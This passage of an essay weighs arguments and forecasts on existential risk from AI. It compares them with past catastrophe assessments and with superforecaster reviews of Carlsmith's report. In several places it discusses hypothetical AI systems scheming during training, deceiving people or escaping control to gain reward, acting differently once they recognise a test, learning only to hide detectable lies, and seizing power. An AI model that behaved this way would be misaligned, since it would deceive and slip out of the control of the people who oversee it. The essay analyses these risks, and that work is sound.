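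Byrnes replied that such an agent is nowhere near able to scheme. Once a model understands that it is in training, nearly any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well, and developers have incentives to train models on long tasks that require planning far ahead. We cannot tell from the experiments with labelled examples or the coin game which goals this kind of training favours. People who train models on long tasks and study the results are best placed to find out.

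### Could a generalist have found the flaw?

The strict counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. Philosophers have long known that this principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. In the three-digit example, the chance that the network learns the rule is one in two if we count only two possibilities, that it learns the rule or doesn't, but one in eight if we count each function separately.

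*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line joins two points on the edge. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose both ends at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
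- If we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole circle, the answer is 1/4.

The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the line. In the same way, "a random goal" is unclear until someone specifies how training selects goals. A random reassignment of rewards in Turner's theorems is just as unclear. A reader needs some geometry but no machine learning to see this.

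Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that evolution couldn't have produced working proteins because nearly all possible sequences are useless. That claim ignores natural selection, just as the strict counting argument ignores whatever training selects for.

A commenter on the Bertrand post objected that almost any way of assigning probabilities to goals would make friendly ones very unlikely. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and added that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the arguments reflect how developers train systems.

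Specialists haven't always been quicker to see the problem. Before deep learning, machine learning researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples would fit those examples and fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope quote the reasoning from a popular 2006 textbook, which pointed out that infinitely many curves pass through any set of points and almost all of them predict new points terribly. Researchers needed experiments with large networks to learn how poorly this reasoning applied to deep learning.

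A careful generalist can therefore reject the step from "most possible goals" to "the probable goal", as Garfinkel did with his example of aeroplane windows. But they still won't know whether the chance of scheming is closer to 25% or 0.1%. That depends on what kind of model training tends to produce, which specialists are still trying to measure.

An AI expert who accepted Belrose and Pope's figure might still disagree with the superforecasters, because scheming isn't the only danger. Carlsmith points out that a model could deceive people or try to escape their control to get a high reward on its current task, without any plan to gain power later.

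## Past catastrophe arguments and who settled them

AI specialists are still trying to measure what kind of model tends to result from training. Specialists in other fields have already checked arguments that a new technology might destroy the world. Several began much as the AI arguments did, with a mechanism that looked possible and an outcome nobody had ever seen. How scientists dealt with them gives some idea of what AI experts would need to settle the arguments about AI.

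### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei hot enough to fuse, the energy they released might heat the nitrogen around them until it fused too, and so on around the world. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, J. Robert Oppenheimer went to Chicago to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, and they decided they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought ignition very unlikely. According to Nautilus, he later told an interviewer that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so when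 physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945, they could not call ignition impossible.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case for safety in a secret report a year after the test. They reasoned that the burning could spread only if hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Hot electrons give off X-rays, and air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating more air. The physicists therefore calculated a ratio:

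safety factor = rate of energy loss through radiation ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

The reaction dies out if it loses energy faster than it gains it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know the true fusion rate, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every fusion released the largest plausible amount of energy and, in one version of the calculation, that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They ended by asking for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

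In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory acquired an accelerator to make the missing measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, what the data was for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, without igniting the atmosphere.

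A person with no physics can follow the comparison between gains and losses, but only nuclear physicists could supply the numbers. Being a good physicist in another field wasn't enough. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize later that year for work on high pressures, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea, and admitted he didn't know much nuclear physics. The nuclear physicists had never had the feedback on burning atmospheres that would make their intuition trustworthy, but they could calculate the answer from laws they had tested in other settings.

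### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed in print whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. He called a disaster "not plausible", but journalists started asking questions. Brookhaven's director then chose four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes.

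The fear was that a strangelet would turn any nucleus it absorbed into more strange matter, until it had converted the whole Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, broke this into four conditions:

- strange matter is stable in large amounts
- very small lumps of it last long enough to matter
- the collider can make such a lump
- the lump has a negative electric charge

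Specialists considered each condition unlikely. The reviewers also looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. They have caused roughly 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon.

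The reviewers also used cosmic rays to assess the worry that a violent collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. About 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us by now. The collider would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>, so the reviewers put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 10<sup>47</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>.

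These natural tests weren't conclusive. A strangelet that a cosmic ray produced on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, whereas a collider could produce a slow one. Other physicists avoided this problem by considering collisions in open space, but their limit failed if strangelets decayed before a star could absorb them. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that the Brookhaven reviewers had changed their position after criticism and now accepted that none of the limits from observation ruled out strangelets with particular unlucky properties. Kent didn't think this affected the theoretical arguments for safety, which the reviewers had come to rely on most. Searches at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found no strangelets, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific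 Risks* (2008).

Five years after the collider started running, Nick Bostrom and the cosmologist Max Tegmark found another gap in the argument that it was safe. If collisions in space often destroyed planets, every observer would still be living on a planet that had survived, so our survival can't show that such collisions are safe. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

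The specialists had missed the gap, which a careful reader could have noticed without knowing any particle physics. But Tegmark and Bostrom needed astronomical data and some of the Brookhaven reviewers' analysis to work out how much it mattered.

The next alarm was about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that it could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

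Cosmic rays would make such black holes too, but at nearly the speed of light. Those with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth. Neutral ones might fly straight through, while a slow one from the LHC might stay and grow. So Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. The result depended on the distance below which gravity would feel the extra dimensions:

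- If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so any errors would tend to overstate the danger. But their answer applies only to the LHC's energies. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful.

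### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Mangano once spoke of odds below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a figure isn't robust, because the chance of a mistake is far higher.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

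P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X given A), the risk of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

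One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a safety report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and they admit we have very little idea what it is. They think the best remedy is to have several independent arguments. They praise Giddings and Mangano for this, because the argument from dense stars still works if black holes don't evaporate.

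Specialists have made serious mistakes even in physics. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing heat inside it.

The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 is a more alarming example. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, and its yield of 15 megatons was roughly twice what its designers had calculated. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues give the usual explanation, that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel.

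*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) concludes that this explanation is false. It sounds convincing because physicists did raise their estimate of how readily the reaction occurs more than sixfold in the months after the test. But when Bates, Chadwick and their colleagues at Los Alamos ran modern calculations, lithium-7 added little to the yield. The Livermore weapons laboratory got similar results with its own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect the original calculations had some other weakness, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood. So the experts got the yield wrong by a factor of two, and people, including some at Los Alamos, then repeated a wrong explanation for decades.

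An error that size doesn't matter if the safety margin is a factor of a trillion, but it could eliminate a margin that is only a factor of two. Similarly, Jaffe and colleagues thought people could trust the theory about strangelets when it implied a safety margin of many orders of magnitude.

Ord and colleagues' correction matters most for tiny probabilities, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The correction could still matter for the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Suppose a superforecaster's reasons support that figure but have a 10% chance of being badly mistaken. If the risk would then be 3%, the overall estimate rises only to about 0.64%. If it would be 30%, the estimate rises to about 3.3%, slightly above the AI experts' median. Allowing for mistakes could therefore close all or hardly any of the gap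 between the two groups, depending on how high the risk would be if the reasons were mistaken, which nobody knows how to calculate. Some superforecasters may also have made this allowance already.

### Grey goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed using tiny machines to build things molecule by molecule. One worry was that they might copy themselves, escape, and consume the living world, a scenario Drexler called "grey goo". Many scientists dismissed his tiny robots as too absurd to discuss, although Physics World treated the flaws in his vision as worth examining.

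In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that machines that don't copy themselves would do the job more simply and efficiently. He still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but he had changed the argument by asking what engineers would have a reason to build, much as Garfinkel did with aeroplane windows.

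This is a better answer to the fear of an accident than to the fear that somebody might build replicators on purpose. It also doesn't apply easily to AI. Developers can make products without self-replicating machines, but they want AI systems that plan and act on their own because such systems are useful, which is the second premise of Carlsmith's argument.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. Biologists may one day be able to build a mirror bacterium, in which every such molecule is reversed.

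In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might slip past the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. If it escaped from a laboratory, it might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

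The group included immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They wrote that "most of us were initially skeptical" of major risks. This makes their agreement better evidence than agreement among people who joined a field because they were already worried. But anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign the warning, so we can't infer from the list of authors what share of specialists would agree after studying the question.

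Non-specialists also suspected that mirror life could be dangerous, but it took immunologists to say which immune defences would fail against it. Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a National Academies workshop listed a 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 article in *WIRED* that had raised similar concerns. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including mirror life.

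Nobody has settled how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Researchers have tested parts of the argument and found, for instance, that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. But Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and they accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at using many common nutrients.

Even so, scientists broadly agree about what to do. The synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, has said that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating mirror life is a very bad idea, as Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Agreement is easier because scientists would give up little, since they can make useful mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria. Giving up advanced AI would be a far bigger sacrifice,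 so people are less likely to agree to it while the size of the risk is uncertain.

### What the AI arguments lack

The atmosphere, collider and grey goo cases are useful for showing what allowed specialists to reach an answer, but counting them as false alarms is a poor way to judge how likely AI is to be another. The list is short and includes only famous cases picked with hindsight. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection also applies, since nobody would be left to list a technology that had destroyed humanity.

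Physicists had well-tested laws, such as the ones for how hot electrons radiate. AI researchers know every step of the training procedure, but they have no comparable law connecting it to the goals a system ends up with. Turner's theorems are proven, but they don't describe training. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias towards simple functions that looks more like a law of training, but their networks were small.

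The physicists also had a test they could calculate, and both sides could accept it before knowing the result. If air loses energy faster than it gains it, the fire goes out. For AI scheming, the closest equivalent might be the share of successful parameter settings that produce schemers, but researchers can't yet tell which settings do.

There is no good natural test for AI risk either. People are intelligent and some of them seek power, but developers don't make AI systems the way evolution made people, and specialists disagree about how much the difference matters. Today's AI systems are a closer comparison, but they lack what might make future systems dangerous, which is a real chance to take power and keep it. Fast black holes from cosmic rays are a roughly similar case, because they lack the slow speed that might make black holes from a collider dangerous. Giddings and Mangano could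 calculate the effect of that difference in speed and then look for stars dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Nobody can yet do the same for the difference in opportunity between today's AI systems and future ones. A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise when physicists measure nitrogen nuclei.

The AI arguments are therefore more like the argument about mirror bacteria, which specialists also can't settle with a decisive calculation or natural test. Those specialists can still check parts of it, because they know a great deal about how immune systems recognise proteins. AI researchers can check parts of the AI arguments too, such as whether training a model on bad advice makes it behave badly in other ways, or whether an auditor can find a model's hidden habit. If a group of machine learning researchers who began as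 sceptics spent a year on the whole case and published their estimates whichever way they moved, the results would be better evidence of what expertise adds than the median estimate of 29 AI experts.

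## Which premises superforecasters reject

Superforecasters have already done a smaller version of that exercise. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research, had them review Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which sets out the six-premise argument. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, funded the review through a $231,000 contract.

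In September 2022, 21 superforecasters each reviewed the report alone and gave a probability for each premise. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge each other and more superforecasters could join in. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. The table compares those medians with Carlsmith's original probabilities. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true.

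| Premise (by 2070) | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: powerful, agentic AI becomes feasible | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build it | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: aligned versions are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures: misaligned AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
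| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |

Superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and each of the last three a lower one. Multiplied together, the first three come to about 42% for superforecasters (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58) and about 21% for Carlsmith (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40). The last three come to 0.5% for superforecasters (0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40) and about 25% for Carlsmith (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), a difference of about 49 times. Multiplying all six gives about 0.2% for superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith.

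These superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that aligning powerful AI would be much harder than building something misaligned and tempting to use, so they did not dismiss the alignment problem. The two sides' estimates were still close after the fourth premise. The superforecasters' figures imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's imply about 14%.

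Faster AI progress since 2023 wouldn't change the superforecasters' overall estimate much by itself. Even if they became certain of the first premise, their overall estimate would rise by only a quarter.

### Damage, human response and ethics

The largest disagreement is over whether a disaster costing a trillion dollars would grow until humanity permanently lost control. Carlsmith compares that amount of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas and doesn't think total disempowerment would necessarily follow. An AI system would still have to get hold of things like money, computing power, factories or weapons while people tried to stop it.

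The historical evidence on how well people would respond is mixed. Accidents at nuclear power stations helped persuade the United States and other countries to build fewer of them. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse. Someone who has studied regulation or disasters may be better at weighing these examples than someone who trains models.

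Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares expects governments to waste any warning they get, and points out that they haven't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but thinks that if an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, the international reaction would be extreme. Soares agrees that it might be, but doubts that an AI could ever kill that many people without being able to kill everyone.

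That last point is partly technical, because it depends on how suddenly AI systems become more capable. Alignment expertise also helps in judging whether people would learn the right lesson from an early failure. Carlsmith warns that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies they would detect. The failures would then seem to stop while the underlying problem remained. So alignment experts probably know something useful about the fourth and fifth premises, but it isn't clear that they know more than others about how governments and companies would respond.

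The sixth premise is partly an ethical question, and someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future might reject it. Neither forecasting skill nor knowledge of machine learning settles that question. If we leave the premise out, the chance of disempowerment is about 0.5% on the superforecasters' figures and 5.4% on Carlsmith's. So ethics explains some of the disagreement, but a tenfold gap remains.

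### Why the answers don't multiply to 1%

When superforecasters estimated the chance that all six premises are true, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their median answers for each premise. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the product of the medians generally isn't the median of each person's product. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying these gives 1%. But the three people's products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

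The method can also mislead people about what they believe. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns against splitting an event into many stages, giving each a probability and trusting the small number that results. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each one 50%, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that people make with this method:

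- They don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding stages lowers the total.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is still mathematically valid. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a forecaster who took part in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its best forecasters used the method "all the time".

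The third mistake doesn't explain why the superforecasters gave disempowerment a probability as low as 5%, since a cautious answer would be nearer the middle. The first mistake is a more plausible explanation. To judge that premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world where misaligned AI has already done over a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, many of today's reasons for confidence, such as the hope that developers would catch dangerous systems early, would already have failed.

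Some superforecasters seem not to have assumed that the earlier premises were true when they estimated the later ones. At least 12 of the 21 gave an overall estimate that matches the product of their six answers. But one gave 15% overall when the product was 0.4%, and another gave 5% when the product was 0.007%. These two gave the last premise only 10% and 6%, close to their overall estimates. They may have estimated the chance of catastrophe from today's position, without assuming that humanity had already lost power.

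But the fallacy can't fully explain the difference, because it was reversed in the first round, when the medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9% and the median overall estimate was 0.3%. By May 2023 the product had fallen to 0.2% and the overall estimate had risen to 1%. Some of that change may have come from the superforecasters who joined later. Still, the 1% is probably a better guide to what the group believed, since the product combines answers from different people. Carlsmith's original estimate is five times that 1%, compared with 25 times the product.

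The superforecasters also gave a higher estimate of the risk when the question didn't list any premises. Assuming AGI existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200. They gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070, which implies a risk of about 2.4% from those cases alone. The later deadline accounts for some of the increase, but nobody can tell how much.

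Soares thinks the same fallacy makes Carlsmith's estimate too low. Anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each of six premises about 50% ends up near 1.6%, whereas three such premises give 12.5%. Soares's own probabilities came to 77% with three premises and about 69% with six, so he didn't fully avoid the effect even though he was watching for it.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need several things to be true, and that multiplying the probabilities is right in those cases. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. His own three-premise version also came to about 5%, although he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. The number of separate steps in the argument depends on whether the same cause would make several premises true together. For example, a very sudden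 jump in AI's abilities would make both the damage and the loss of control more likely.

### Did knowing about AI make a difference?

Good Judgment labelled ten of the first 21 reviewers AI experts and the other 11 non-experts. All of them were superforecasters, so the two groups differ in AI expertise but have similar forecasting records. Another 12 people, whom Open Philanthropy had invited to review the report, answered a very similar survey, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They included Garfinkel, Soares, Tarsney and Thorstad. The table gives each group's median, leaving out missing answers. The superforecasters' figures come from the first round, before they discussed the questions.

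| Premise | Superforecasters labelled AI experts (10) | Superforecasters labelled non-experts (11) | Invited reviewers (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% | 57.5% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 85% |
| Overall estimate | 0.15% | 0.2–0.4% | 2.75% |

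The non-experts' overall median is a range because three of them didn't give a single number. One wrote "20% or around 0%".

Among superforecasters, AI expertise wasn't associated with a higher estimate of the risk. The AI experts were more worried about the difficulty of alignment, but their median overall estimate was slightly lower than the non-experts'. The experts' estimates ranged from almost zero to 15%. Three of the ten experts gave 5% or more, while only two of the 11 non-experts clearly did. The experts' average was 2.9%, and the non-experts' was between 1.7% and 3.6%, depending on how one reads the unclear answers. With so few people, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

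The label also doesn't distinguish machine learning expertise from alignment expertise. The two groups differed most on the last premise, which is an ethical question that knowledge of AI gives no obvious reason to answer differently. The gap could be due to chance, or some reviewers may have interpreted the question in another way.

The invited reviewers gave a median of 2.75%, close to the 3% the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction. On alignment difficulty they fell between the two groups of superforecasters, but they thought high-impact failures and disempowerment were far more likely than the superforecasters did. This is some evidence that people who have studied AI risk closely differ from superforecasters mainly about what misaligned AI would do and whether people could stop it. But Open Philanthropy chose these reviewers, and they disagreed widely, with Thorstad estimating 0.00002%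 and Soares above 77%.

Good forecasters don't always give low estimates either. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, spent several weekly meetings discussing Carlsmith's report. In 2022, 11 of them gave a combined estimate of 25% that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. The figure was 14% among the five who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. Estimates across the group ranged from 3% to 91.5%, even though its members had good forecasting records and had read the same report carefully.

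### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith doubted the superforecasters' long-run record and their written reasons, and said he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. He was also less willing to defer to forecasters on the last premise because he regarded it as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics.

He accepted that he couldn't ignore the result altogether. If a higher estimate from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, a lower one should make him less worried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he started at 10% and thought there was an 80% chance that their estimate would be lower than his. If he would have moved up to 14% had it not been lower, he has to move down to 9% when it is, because the average of his possible new estimates should equal his old one: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%. A result he largely expected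 should therefore move him only a little.

Carlsmith's point about ethics is reasonable, but it covers only a small part of the disagreement. The superforecasters' estimate was lower than his by a factor of 2.4 on the last premise, and by a factor of about 21 on high-impact failures and disempowerment combined. Those two premises are forecasts about events. Carlsmith also warned in the original report that his friends and colleagues were "heavily selected" for being concerned about AI, and that his own estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood. The superforecasters' 1% was at the bottom of that range.

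## Whether superforecasters' written objections rest on misunderstanding

Carlsmith changed his view only a little, partly because the superforecasters' written reasons didn't persuade him. People may give unpersuasive reasons because they have misunderstood an argument, or because they understand it, find it weak and struggle to say why. If misunderstanding keeps superforecasters' estimates low, a good explanation of the case for AI risk should raise them.

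Some observers suspected misunderstanding when the XPT's results came out. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough to absorb them. The tournament produced five million words of written reasons, but two participants described less argument than that total might suggest. Damien Laird recalled that teams posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes these complaints and describes a study designed partly to test them.

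### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published it in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Eleven participants were sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two of them domain experts. The other eleven, who were worried about AI, were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers found them through a wide search that began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

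The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

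The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Only part of that fall came from the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

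The organisers picked sceptics who had explained their forecasts well and put the chance of extinction below 1% in the XPT. These people probably understood the arguments better than most superforecasters. But the organisers also excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded, so we can't infer from the study how a typical superforecaster would respond to 80 hours of explanation.

### Summarising the other side

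At the end, participants listed what they thought were the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each group's own arguments with the other group's version and found that they mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics argued that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that the concerned group pointed to fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and companies' incentives to cut corners. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, wrote in the concerned group's voice and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

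Both versions had gaps, though. The concerned group's list began with the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left this out. Sceptics were also much more likely to list the argument that we should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. This is easier for a sceptic to accept, but it misses that the concerned group was so worried because they thought a terrible outcome was quite likely.

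The concerned group's version had no separate entry for the objection that we lack good evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people, although a few members mentioned it briefly. This was a serious omission, because the case for AI risk depends heavily on which goals AI systems will have.

Someone can also summarise an argument fairly without grasping why it has force, just as a chess player can repeat a grandmaster's reasons for sacrificing a queen without seeing why the sacrifice wins. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. The researchers call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems fairer. In a harder test, similar to Collins's imitation game,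 concerned participants would read arguments for AI risk, some written by their own side and some by sceptics pretending to be worried, and try to tell which were which.

### Objections that look like misreadings

The objections that sceptics wrote during the project are better evidence than their summaries, and some look like misunderstandings. Flint asked, "Why kill us when we are entirely irrelevant and insignificant?" Blake pointed out that nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach. But the usual argument doesn't require an AI to hate people. Several concerned participants replied that it might kill us as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. Another sceptic, Ike, made the same point by noting that humans have driven many species to extinction without intending to.

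Even so, the sceptics had a reason to ask about intent, because the forecasting question counted only outcomes in which AI killed nearly everyone or left the survivors in ruins for a million years. An indifferent AI might destroy cities and ignore people on remote islands. Pascal, a concerned participant, asked whether the sceptics would change their estimates if an AI could kill everyone using less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint agreed that this would matter, and Claire thought people might even get rid of ants if it took so small a share of their resources. Pascal agreed that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone with so small a share if it had only made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, without inventing radically new technologies. The sceptics' question about intent led to a real disagreement about how powerful AI will become, even though it looked naive.

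But the difficulty of killing the last survivors can't explain most of the gap between the groups. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

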